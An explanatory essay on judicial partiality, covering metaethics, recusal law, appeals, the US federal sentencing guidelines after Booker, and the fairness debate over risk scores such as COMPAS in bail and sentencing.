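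Sotomayor's lecture also quoted Minow's view that there is "no objective stance but only a series of perspectives". If that were literally true, a Latina's conclusions could be different from a white man's but not better. To call one conclusion better, Sotomayor needs a standard that doesn't belong to just one perspective.

### If some moral answers are correct

Part of that standard can come from the law and the facts. Where these leave the result open, the question is whether some moral answers are correct. This is a question for metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any are true. Moral realists think some are true whatever anyone believes. Sotomayor described a Minnesota case in which three female judges, with two men dissenting, limited the visits of a father who had abused his child. If realists are right, one side may have been correct about what mattered more,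 and the split need not mean that the women and the men had different standpoints.

On this view, a ruling that depends on a value can be correct as well as fair. A judge's belief that a child's safety matters more than a father's wish to see the child is no more a mere preference than her belief that fire burns. The judge may also be wrong about values, so she has a reason to listen to the side she disagrees with.

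The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised the strongest objection in *The Irrelevance of Moral Objectivity* (1992). He argued that even if there are moral truths, judges disagree about what they are and have no agreed method for settling the disagreement. The outcome of the father's case still depends on which judges hear it. Scientists disagree too, but they usually agree about what sort of evidence would settle the matter. The possibility that one judge's moral beliefs are true doesn't explain why they should bind the losing party, because the dissenting judge's beliefs may be the true ones.

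Moral realists can answer that disagreement doesn't make all opinions equally good. Courts once accepted that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, and most people now think this was a moral mistake, not just a difference in taste. This is a good reason to think judges can improve their moral views. But it doesn't show who should have the final say while they disagree, so even a realist still has to explain what gives a court its authority.

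### If no moral answers are correct

The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics* (1977) that there are no objective values. He thought that people who call cruelty wrong are trying to describe a fact that doesn't exist. If he was right, a judge who fills a gap in the law with her values cannot be morally correct. She can still be impartial between the parties, because whether she listens to both and applies the same standard to each is a fact about her behaviour. Mackie's view does, however, raise doubt about why anyone ought to obey her.

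One answer is democratic authority. If no value is correct, a judge has no special insight that entitles her to overrule the voters, so she should follow the legislature they elected. But hard cases arise where the legislature has not made a clear choice. The deeper objection is that democracy also rests on a value, that people are entitled to an equal say in making the law, and someone who thinks no moral claim is true cannot consistently hold it.

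Another answer is procedure. Two neighbours who disagree about everything else may both prefer a court to a fight. Before they know who will win, they could agree to an independent judge who hears both of them and explains her decision. They can agree because of what they both want, without relying on any moral truth. But the agreement binds only people who want the same thing. A neighbour strong enough to win the fight may have no reason to accept the court. If he obeys only because he fears the police, the court has power over him but not necessarily a right to his obedience.

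Procedure also does little to limit what the law may demand. A court could listen patiently to a family and then confiscate their shop because a statute forbids people of their religion to own one. If legitimacy required only fair procedure, the family would have no complaint against the court. Mackie's followers can condemn the statute and campaign to repeal it, but they can't say it would be unjust even if everyone approved of it. Many people see this as a strong reason to believe some moral answers are correct, although it doesn't prove they are.

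## How courts guard against partiality

Besides relying on judges' good character, courts remove judges from cases in which they have a stake, protect them from outside pressure and let higher courts correct their mistakes. Each safeguard deals with only some kinds of partiality.

### Recusal

Recusal is meant for judges who have a personal reason to favour one side. A party who alleges actual bias must show that the judge was prejudiced, which is rarely possible because judges seldom disclose their prejudices and courts do not cross-examine them about their thoughts. Most parties therefore allege apparent bias, which depends on how the circumstances would look to an outsider.

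English courts ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer who had considered the facts would see a real possibility of bias. Lord Hope set out this test in *Porter v Magill*, which the House of Lords decided in 2001. John Magill, an auditor, had investigated Westminster City Council for selling council homes in marginal wards to gain votes. He announced his provisional findings at a press conference, and the council's former leader, Shirley Porter, complained that he had already made up his mind. Lord Hope thought the press conference was a mistake, but not one that would make such an observer see a real possibility of bias.

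The observer is imaginary, so judges must decide what she would think. If she knows how the legal profession works, she will not be shocked that a judge once shared an office with one of the barristers. But the more she knows, the more she resembles a judge, and the less her view reflects how the court looks to the losing party.

In the Pinochet ruling of 1999, the House of Lords extended the automatic rule about financial interests to judges who are closely involved with a party in promoting a cause. Lord Hoffmann had to be disqualified because of his work for the Amnesty charity, even though it was unpaid, and the ruling did not depend on how an observer would see his role. An automatic rule is easy to apply and avoids arguments about the judge's honesty. It can also force a court to repeat its work, as when the Law Lords had to hear the whole Pinochet appeal again.

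In *Caperton v. Massey* (2009), the US Supreme Court held by five to four that a West Virginia judge should have withdrawn from a case because the risk of actual bias was too great, whether or not he was in fact biased. A jury had ordered the Massey coal company to pay $50 million. Before the appeal, Massey's chairman spent about $3 million to help Brent Benjamin win election to the state's highest court. Benjamin refused to withdraw and joined the three-to-two majority that overturned the award. After the Supreme Court's ruling, the West Virginia court heard the appeal without him and ruled for Massey again.

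Chief Justice John Roberts, who dissented, listed 40 questions that the ruling left open, such as how much money is too much. Smaller donations may matter too. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a study which found that lawyers' campaign contributions in Georgia influenced judges' rulings in those lawyers' cases. This influence is hard to prove, because lawyers may prefer to support judges who already agree with them. But if it exists, a rule for extreme cases will not address it.

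### Judges who rule on their own bias

Benjamin himself decided that he could sit in Massey's case. American judges often rule first on requests for their own recusal, which fits badly with the principle that nobody may be a judge in their own cause. They may also be poor at judging their own impartiality. When Rachlinski, Johnson and their colleagues asked 36 judges at a conference how well they avoided racial prejudice, 35 placed themselves in the top half of the group.

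A court could give the decision to another judge, though this would cause some delay. California and some other states let each side reject one judge without proving bias. The parties then don't have to persuade a judge that she is prejudiced, but lawyers can also use the rule to avoid a judge merely because she is strict.

Even a perfect recusal system would leave most influences on judges in place. A court can replace a judge who owns shares in a company involved in the case, but any replacement will also have political views and be susceptible to anchoring.

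### Reasons and appeals

The duty to give reasons is meant to prevent hasty or arbitrary decisions. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately answer that the ball costs 10 cents. If they wrote out the sum, they would see that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Judges, like most adults, gave wrong answers to most of the questions on a short test of this kind. Rachlinski and Wistrich think that writing an opinion can expose similar mistakes, because a judge who struggles to justify her first impression may realise that it was wrong.

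Written reasons are less useful for showing why a judge reached a decision. In the simulated war-crimes appeal, the judges favoured the more sympathetic party, and the precedent had no detectable effect. But Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who ran the experiment, report that the judges' written reasons concentrated on precedent and policy. An appeal court reading those opinions would have found little sign that sympathy had influenced the decisions.

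Appeals deal with legal errors and with rulings that no reasonable judge could make. In the US federal courts, parties appeal about 11% of cases, and the appeal courts reverse about 15% of those, or fewer than two in every hundred cases filed. This low rate would not matter much if the possibility of an appeal made trial judges more careful. Epstein, Landes and Posner found that the politics of appeal judges influenced the decisions of the trial judges below them, which suggests that trial judges try to avoid reversal. Other studies have found no clear effect.

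Judges can also shield their decisions from appeal. Max Schanzenbach and Emerson Tiller studied federal judges who wanted to give a shorter sentence than the sentencing guidelines recommended. A judge could justify this with a finding of fact, which appeal courts are reluctant to overturn, or with a legal argument, which they examine more closely. Democratic appointees relied more on findings of fact when the appeal judges above them were mostly Republicans.

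### Panels and random assignment

A panel of judges can correct one member's mistake. Suppose three judges each decide 20% of cases wrongly, and their errors are unrelated. All three will be wrong in 0.2³, or 0.8%, of cases, and exactly two will be wrong in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8, or 9.6%. The majority will therefore be wrong in only 10.4% of cases. But if all three share a prejudice that leads them to make the same mistakes, the panel will still be wrong in 20% of cases. This is a reason to mix judges of different parties and backgrounds, and judges on mixed panels do moderate one another's votes.

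Panels take up three judges' time, so trial courts seldom use them. Informal consultation takes less time, but its benefits may not last. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) notes that in the Second Circuit experiment, judges who were used to discussing sentences with two colleagues were no more consistent than others. Discussion may still have helped in the cases they discussed.

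Assigning cases to judges at random prevents lawyers and officials from choosing a judge who favours their side, but only if courts follow the procedure. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013) describes federal courts where semi-retired judges may choose which types of case they hear. To test for random assignment, Yang checked whether judges in the same courthouse received defendants of similar age, sex, race, education and family size. After she dropped courthouses that failed this test or had too few cases, about 270,000 of her 636,000 cases remained.

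Assigning cases by lottery stops a prosecutor from choosing the harshest judge in the courthouse, but it doesn't make judges agree, so some defendants will still get that judge.

### Secure tenure

Secure tenure protects judges from people who could punish them for a ruling. Immigration judges, whom the government can dismiss, and many elected judges lack this protection. Pennsylvania judges, who face a vote every ten years on whether to keep their jobs, gave harsher sentences around the time of the vote.

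Life tenure protects judges from outside pressure, but they may still want promotion. Rachlinski and Wistrich report that federal judges who were candidates for promotion gave longer sentences than other judges. Tenure also does nothing about a judge's own prejudices, and it makes a biased judge hard to remove.

### Training and feedback

Anti-bias training is meant to counter prejudices that judges don't notice, and some evidence suggests that warning judges about them could help. In the study that tested judges for implicit bias, their biases affected their decisions when the researchers only hinted at a defendant's race. When race was obvious, white judges treated Black and white defendants identically, perhaps because they took more care.

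Making such care last is harder. In 2016 Calvin Lai and his colleagues tested nine short exercises on more than 6,000 students. All nine reduced implicit racial preferences at first, but none had an effect a few hours or days later. Patrick Forscher and his colleagues reviewed nearly 500 studies in 2019 and found little sign that changing people's implicit bias changed their behaviour. Most participants were not judges, and a longer course might do more, but a court should not assume that a training day has made its rulings fairer.

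Feedback seems more promising. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a study of baseball umpires who showed racial preferences in calling balls and strikes, but not when they knew that a machine was scoring their calls. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that judges keep records of their own sentences and bail decisions, and use checklists in routine cases. But nothing can show a judge the right sentence the way a camera can show an umpire where a pitch crossed the plate.

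### The federal sentencing guidelines

The most ambitious attempt to make judges more consistent began in 1973, when Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, called his colleagues' freedom to choose sentences "terrifying and intolerable" in a society that claimed to follow the rule of law. Some judges gave the maximum sentence to men who refused the draft, while others gave them almost no prison time. Frankel argued that the disagreement was a problem whichever judges were right. He also helped organise the Second Circuit experiment, which seemed to confirm his fears.

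Liberals who wanted equal treatment joined conservatives who thought judges were too lenient, and Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act in 1984. It abolished parole for new federal offenders and created the U.S. Sentencing Commission, whose guidelines took effect in November 1987. The guidelines centre on a table with 258 boxes. A judge finds the row for the seriousness of the offence and the column for the defendant's criminal record, and the box where they meet gives a sentencing range in months. At offence level 20, a defendant with little or no record faces 33 to 41 months, and one with the worst type of record faces 70 to 87. Judges could go outside the range in unusual cases. They could also go below it if the defendant had helped to prosecute someone else, but only if the prosecutor asked.

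Anderson and colleagues measured the effect by comparing judges in the same office who received cases at random. The average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87 and by about 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. The gap shrank proportionally less in months because sentences had become longer.

The guidelines may not have caused all of the reduction in sentencing differences. In 1986 Congress also introduced severe mandatory minimum sentences for drug offences, which left judges less choice. The differences had also already narrowed in cases that began in 1988 or 1989, only about half of which fell under the guidelines. Before the reform, a parole board decided when most prisoners were released, using a similar table of its own. Differences in time served may therefore have been smaller than differences in sentences, and may have fallen by less.

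### What happened after *Booker*

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were raising sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The Court made the guidelines advisory. In two decisions in December 2007, it told appeal courts to defer more to trial judges, and it allowed trial judges to depart from the guidelines because of policy disagreements.

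Yang used these changes to study what judges do with greater freedom. She estimated how much longer a sentence a defendant would get from a judge one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average. If judges' severity follows a bell curve, about one judge in six is at least that harsh. She also measured how much judges differed in how often they went below the recommended range without a request from the prosecutor:

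| Period | Extra months, all cases | Extra months, cases without a mandatory minimum charge | Difference in rate of going below the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2000 to April 2003: guidelines binding | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 points |
| May 2003 to January 2005: binding, with stricter appeals | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 points |
| January 2005 to November 2007: advisory | 4.7 | 2.4 | 5.9 points |
| December 2007 to September 2009: advisory, with more lenient appeals | 5.3 | 3.3 | 7.4 points |

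The effect of getting a harsher judge doubled, but about half of the increase came before *Booker*. In cases without a mandatory minimum charge, the effect was hardly larger at the end of the period than just before the ruling. Sentences below the guideline range are better evidence that the law mattered. Judges differed least in their use of these sentences when appeal courts reviewed them most strictly, and more than twice as much after the Supreme Court loosened both the guidelines and the review on appeal. This pattern is also some of the best evidence that appeals restrain judges, although stricter review did not make sentence lengths more alike.

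Judges appointed after *Booker* departed from the guidelines more often than their colleagues, both above and below the recommended range. *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2014) suggests that these judges were less anchored to the guidelines because they had never had to follow them.

*Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019), a U.S. Sentencing Commission study of 30 cities, found that differences between judges grew more slowly after 2011. More recently, TRAC compared judges' median prison sentences within 159 federal courthouses. The medians were identical in seven courthouses, differed by six months or less in another thirty, and differed by more than five years in five.

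### Discretion moves to prosecutors

Critics argue that mandatory guidelines moved discretion from judges to prosecutors. Suppose two men are arrested for the same robbery, and both had a gun. If a prosecutor charges only one of them with a gun offence that carries a five-year minimum, the judge must send that man to prison for at least five years, even if she would like to treat the two alike. Police can influence sentences too, because the sentence for a drug offence can depend on the quantity sold, and an undercover agent often decides how large a deal to propose.

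Anderson and colleagues report that in 1994 judges reduced sentences for help with other prosecutions in 8.5% of cases in Connecticut and 49.3% in eastern Pennsylvania. Only prosecutors could request these reductions, and differences in how much defendants helped are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Judges also pass sentence in open court, where the parties can challenge their reasons, while prosecutors usually choose charges in private.

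Yang's later study found that prosecutors seemed to use mandatory minimums selectively, depending on which judge would pass sentence. They can do this by replacing the original charges after they learn who has the case. Some of the apparent difference between judges may therefore come from prosecutors.

The same problem affects research on race. In *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, Starr and Rehavi followed federal cases from arrest to sentence. Black men received sentences about 10% longer than those of white men with similar records who were arrested for similar offences. Prosecutors' decisions to bring mandatory minimum charges could explain at least half of this gap, and perhaps all of it. Outside drug cases, prosecutors were nearly twice as likely to bring such charges against Black men. Unrecorded differences between the cases might justify some of these decisions.

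Researchers disagree about whether *Booker* made racial gaps worse. The Sentencing Commission reported that the sentencing gap between similar Black and white men grew from 5.5% before the ruling to 19.5% after it. Starr and Rehavi objected that the Commission had compared men with the same recommended sentence, which ignores any unfairness in the charges that produced the recommendation. When they measured the gap from the arrest onward, they found no increase. *Free at Last?* (Yang, 2015) did find an increase, and reported that Black defendants received two months more than white defendants after the ruling.

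*Booker* is also an imperfect natural experiment, because it applied to every federal court on the same day, leaving no comparison group. Starr and Rehavi therefore looked for a jump in disparity immediately afterwards. They found none, but their method could miss a slow change. In *Did Booker Increase Disparity?*, Starr (2024) still considers the evidence for an increase unpersuasive.

### Consistent but harsh

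Another objection is that judges can agree on sentences that are too long. The average federal sentence in Anderson and colleagues' data rose from 29 months in 1986–87 to 38 months in 1992–93. If the guidelines reduced disagreement mainly by making lenient judges stricter, they left many defendants worse off and nobody better off.

Crack cocaine was the clearest example. Under the 1986 law, five grams of crack led to the same five-year minimum as 500 grams of powder cocaine, and most of the people sentenced for crack were Black. Anderson and colleagues do not count this as disparity, because the rule was the same for every judge. One of the December 2007 rulings, *Kimbrough*, let judges who thought the guidelines' treatment of crack was wrong give shorter sentences than the guidelines recommended. Defendants whose judges agreed with the guidelines did not benefit, so sentencing became less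 consistent, but some sentences probably became fairer.

Sentences can become more lenient without becoming less consistent. Law360 reports that judges in Oklahoma City sentenced further below the guidelines after *Booker*, but that the differences between judges shrank.

The guidelines also discouraged judges from considering much of a defendant's life. *The New Lawlessness in Sentencing* (2026) criticises the guidelines for telling judges to disregard, in most cases, things like a traumatic childhood or untreated mental illness. The Commission removed this guidance in 2025. Judges now have more room to be merciful, but they may disagree about who deserves mercy.

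In a 2010 survey of federal trial judges, 75% thought a system of advisory guidelines served the purposes of sentencing best, and only 3% preferred mandatory guidelines. The judges were answering a question about limits on their own power, so their answers are weak evidence that the advisory system is fairer to defendants.

### Imperfect judges and fair courts

These safeguards all assume that judges are imperfect. If judges never made mistakes, nobody would need appeals, and if money could not influence them, Lord Cottenham's shares would not have disqualified him from the canal case. An experiment in which a nightclub's name changes the size of a fine therefore does not show that the courts as a whole are unfair. In most experiments, the judges worked alone, with no lawyer to point out irrelevant information and no higher court to correct their decisions.

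Studies of real decisions are harder to dismiss, because the judges made those decisions with the safeguards already in place. Asylum seekers in San Francisco could appeal, but their chances still depended heavily on which judge they got. Appeals help only people who can bring them, and they do little to correct a prejudice that the higher court shares.

No court can remove all partiality, so it is fairer to blame a court system only for the partiality it could reduce without too much harm or delay. By that standard, the differences between federal sentences are partly excusable, since stricter rules may give prosecutors more power or make every sentence too long. Letting judges rule on their own bias is much harder to excuse, because another judge could usually decide the question with little delay.

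## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

Judges in many American courts see a defendant's risk score when they decide on bail, and in some states when they pass sentence. The score is usually advisory, so the judge still makes the decision.

### Building a risk score

Developers first choose an outcome to predict. Courts care about crime, but nobody has a record of every crime, so most developers use new arrests or convictions instead. Arrests depend on the police as well as on the offender. Suppose 40% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime, and the police arrest three-quarters of them in one neighbourhood and half in the other. The rearrest rates will be 30% and 20%, so an accurate prediction of rearrest will make defendants in the first neighbourhood look more dangerous than those in the second, even though both groups are equally likely to commit another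 crime.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman points out that judges noticed long ago that arrests can reflect police decisions as well as crime. She quotes a 1976 opinion by Justice William Brennan, who suspected that the police arrested reckless young men for drunk driving while young women were "chivalrously escorted home". Some scholars would count only arrests for serious violent crime as reoffending, because these probably depend less on where the police patrol. Developers must also decide whether a minor offence should count as much as a robbery. The general scale in COMPAS, a commercial tool, is meant to predict any new misdemeanour or felony within two years.

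Developers then need records of what happened to earlier defendants. These records show later behavior only for defendants who were released, and they may come from another place or decade. Wisconsin adopted COMPAS in 2012, and four years later nobody had completed a study of how well it worked on the state's offenders. A court that uses such a tool accepts that data from another place or time are better than no data.

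The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a common tool for bail decisions, combines nine factors. Their weights seem to come from a standard statistical model, and the developers rounded them to whole numbers. According to *Man and machine*, most tools in use are simple formulas like this, and hardly any use modern machine learning. COMPAS has a 137-item questionnaire, but equivant, the company behind it, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the items concern an offender's needs and do not affect the risk score.

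COMPAS does not use race as an input, but some of its inputs can be related to race. Black defendants in the United States tend to be younger than white ones, for example, and youth raises a score. Leaving a characteristic out can also be unfair. In Broward County, Florida, 47.5% of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. A judge who didn't know this would think those women more dangerous than they were. The developer has to choose between using the same formula for both sexes and making "high risk" correspond to the same reoffending rate for both.

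Someone must also decide where "high risk" begins. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, with 5 to 7 labelled medium and 8 to 10 high. Lowering the cut-off flags more people who would not have reoffended, and raising it misses more people who will. As with the standard of proof, the right cut-off depends on how bad each mistake is. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that missing a future offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. A ratio of 2.6 would justify flagging anyone whose risk is above 28%, and a ratio of 15 anyone above about 6%. Blackstone, writing about convictions, weighed the two mistakes the other way, holding that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

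The last choice is how to show the result to the judge. A COMPAS report has three bars, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The scores compare the defendant with other people, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of a new offence. The gap between the score and the actual chance is largest for violent crime. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found that only 20% of the people predicted to reoffend violently did so within two years. A judge who sees a long bar marked "violent" may assume the chance is much higher.

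These tools are better than guessing, but not by much. If one defendant reoffends and another does not, COMPAS gives the reoffender the higher score about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. *Man and machine* reports figures between 64% and 73% for six pretrial tools.

### Eric Loomis's sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A report prepared for the judge included COMPAS scores, which rated Loomis a high risk on all three measures. It also warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender went to prison or how severe the sentence was. The judge nevertheless mentioned "the risk assessment tools" among his reasons for ruling out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years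 in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that he could not challenge a COMPAS risk score when the developer kept the formula as a trade secret. His expert witness had testified that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. This is essentially a complaint under the hearing rule. The court replied that Loomis could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his criminal record and point to other evidence that the scores were wrong. That helps a defendant whose record contains a mistake, but one who confirms that he has 12 previous arrests still can't find out whether the formula gives those arrests too much weight.

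Loomis also objected that the scores described groups instead of him. Wisconsin's corrections department says that a young, unemployed offender who was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never been violent. The court thought a judge could still pass an individual sentence by weighing the score with everything else. It rejected a third argument, that COMPAS wrongly took his sex into account, because including sex made the predictions more accurate.

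No justice dissented, but the court limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges may consider the scores when deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, as long as the scores are not decisive and other reasons independently support the sentence. Reports with COMPAS scores must also carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret and that COMPAS was designed for Corrections staff, not sentencing judges.

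These limits are hard to enforce. For an offender like Loomis, asking whether he can live safely in the community is almost the same as asking whether to imprison him. The trial judge said he would have passed the same sentence without the scores. That may be true, but nobody can check it. A judge can usually find other reasons for a severe sentence in a long criminal record.

### The dispute over COMPAS

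Another of the required warnings was that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS rated too many minority offenders as high risk. One of those studies was ProPublica's, which had appeared seven weeks before the ruling. Its reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years. They counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk":

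| Result | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to have been rated higher-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk rating than white defendants of the same age, sex and criminal record who behaved the same way afterwards. This second comparison is harder to interpret because it did not account for other factors COMPAS considers, such as drug use and criminal associates.

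In its *Response to ProPublica*, the developer, Northpointe (later renamed equivant), rejected the charge of bias. It relied on the last row of the table, which shows that roughly six in ten people with a higher-risk rating reoffended, among both Black and white defendants. The rating therefore meant about the same thing for both races. Other researchers added that Black and white defendants with the same score, from 1 to 10, reoffended at about the same rate.

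ProPublica made a mistake about which screening dates to include. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the mistake raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, so the first and last rows of the table are too high. Correcting it hardly changes the error rates in the middle rows, so the disagreement was mainly about which rows show whether a score is fair.

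### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two tests usually conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of reoffenders the tool flags as high risk, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders it flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly flags *pN* × TPR of them. For every correctly flagged person, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Multiplying these gives the number of people it wrongly flags. Dividing that by the number of non-reoffenders, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives

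FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but reoffend at different rates, their false positive rates must differ. Here is an example with 1,000 people in each group, a PPV of 60% and a TPR of 60%:

| Measure | Group with 50% reoffending | Group with 30% reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
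| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 120 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Changing the cut-offs would replace one disparity with another. The developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 17% without changing its PPV, but the tool would flag only 26% of that group's reoffenders. Or the developer could give the second group the same error rates as the first, so that the tool flagged 60% of reoffenders and 40% of non-reoffenders in both. Then only 39% of the second group's flagged members would reoffend, compared with 60% of the first group's, so a judge would need to know the defendant's group to understand the rating.

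The different reoffending rates explain much of the gap in false positive rates in Broward County, but not all of it, because COMPAS also flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones. If white defendants had reoffended as often as Black defendants, with their positive predictive value and true positive rate unchanged, their false positive rate would have been 38% instead of 23%, still below the 45% for Black defendants.

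Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They start with calibration, which means that among people with a score of 30%, for example, 30% reoffend, whatever their group. The average score in each group must then equal its reoffending rate, *p*. Suppose reoffenders have an average score of *x* in both groups, and non-reoffenders have an average score of *y* in both. Then

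*p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, so *p*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)*y*

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, this can hold only if *p* is also the same or the predictions are perfect (*x* = 1 and *y* = 0).

A judge who sorts defendants into dangerous and safe without a computer faces the same conflict, but she is less likely to notice it because nobody calculates her error rates.

### Which measure matters

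Hellman argues that the developer's measure concerns what a judge should believe. If a high score means a 60% risk for one group and a 39% risk for another, a judge can't interpret it without knowing the defendant's group. For Hellman, though, fairness mostly concerns how courts treat people, so she compares the rates of the two kinds of mistake within each group. In Broward County, Black defendants' false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk) was 1.6 times their false negative rate (the share of reoffenders rated low risk). White defendants' false positive rate was only half their false negative rate. COMPAS therefore tended to err against Black defendants and in favour of white ones.

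In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman treats this as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool adds to an earlier injustice, but not as proof of unfairness. She thinks the best remedy is to make the tool more accurate, which may mean letting it consider race. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for Black ones. A tool that ignored race would then count it against both.

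The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that unequal error rates need not be unfair. He imagines people who are each given a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and then sent at random to one of two rooms. A forecaster reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and eight have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten have coins with a 60% chance and ten have coins with a 40% chance. Ten coins land heads in each room, the number expected from the labelled chances.

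The forecaster wrongly predicts heads for 30% of the people in room A whose coins land tails, and for 40% of those in room B. He also misses 10% of the heads in room A and 40% in room B. Nobody was treated unfairly because of their room, since he used the same correct method for everyone. The error rates differ because more of the coins in room B have nearly even odds. Average reoffending rates among released defendants can mislead researchers for a similar reason. Hedden concludes that of the statistical tests he considers, only calibration could be a requirement of fairness.

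Hedden admits that rooms differ from races, since nobody has oppressed the people in room B and their room did not affect which coins they got. Critics writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accept his example but say it does not apply to most of today's automated decision systems, where equal error rates may still matter. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, questions the other half of Hedden's conclusion, pointing out that in ordinary hiring, people do not think a lack of calibration is enough to show unfair bias.

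A score can be calibrated and still be unfair. Suppose the coins had no labels, and the forecaster knew only that everyone's coin had a 10% chance of heads in one room and a 30% chance in the other. He could make calibrated forecasts from each person's room alone. A court that scored defendants this way, by the average for their race, would ignore everything they had done.

Although they reach different conclusions, Hellman and Hedden both accept that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. That evidence is a good reason to examine the data. If the police arrest Black reoffenders more often than white ones, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still exaggerate the difference in crime between the two groups. Mayson (2019) compares prediction to a mirror because it reflects any racial disparity in past records, whether the disparity comes from policing or from real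 differences in offending. Adjusting the formula can change who bears the mistakes, but it can't remove the inequality that the records describe.

### What an algorithm might achieve

In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and different co-authors tested whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than judges. They could not observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose a judge jails a man because he threatened a witness outside the courtroom, and the threat is not in the data. A researcher who assumes the man would have behaved like released defendants with similar records will underestimate his risk, and may wrongly conclude that the judge was too strict.

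*Man and machine* explains that the researchers used differences in leniency between judges who were randomly assigned cases. For example, suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The algorithm could choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, leaving 80. The researchers know how all 90 behaved after release, so they can compare the algorithm's 80 with the strict judge's 80. This doesn't work for defendants whom the algorithm would release but even the most lenient judges jail. For those defendants, the researchers tried several assumptions about their risk.

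In the simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. It could reduce racial disparities at the same time. "Crime" here mostly meant missing court, so the 24.7% figure does not imply an equal drop in offenses such as robbery.

Judges had the most trouble with high-risk defendants. They paid too much attention to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people accused of something minor and jailed low-risk people accused of something serious. Stricter judges jailed additional people at every level of risk, rather than only the next riskiest defendants. Even a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it followed their usual practice more consistently.

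The law in this case allowed judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee or be arrested again, even though they might have had good reasons unrelated to risk. In a 2024 study of the same data, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Letting an algorithm make the decisions where judges made such mistakes improved the results. Whether it should make every decision depended on how one weighed jail against misconduct.

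These simulations used a more advanced algorithm than courts normally have. In a direct comparison, a court that automatically followed the PSA's recommendations would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did.

### What happens when judges see the scores

Virginia introduced risk scores for some felony sentences to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones. But judges often departed from the recommendations, and *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that they used the scores less over time.

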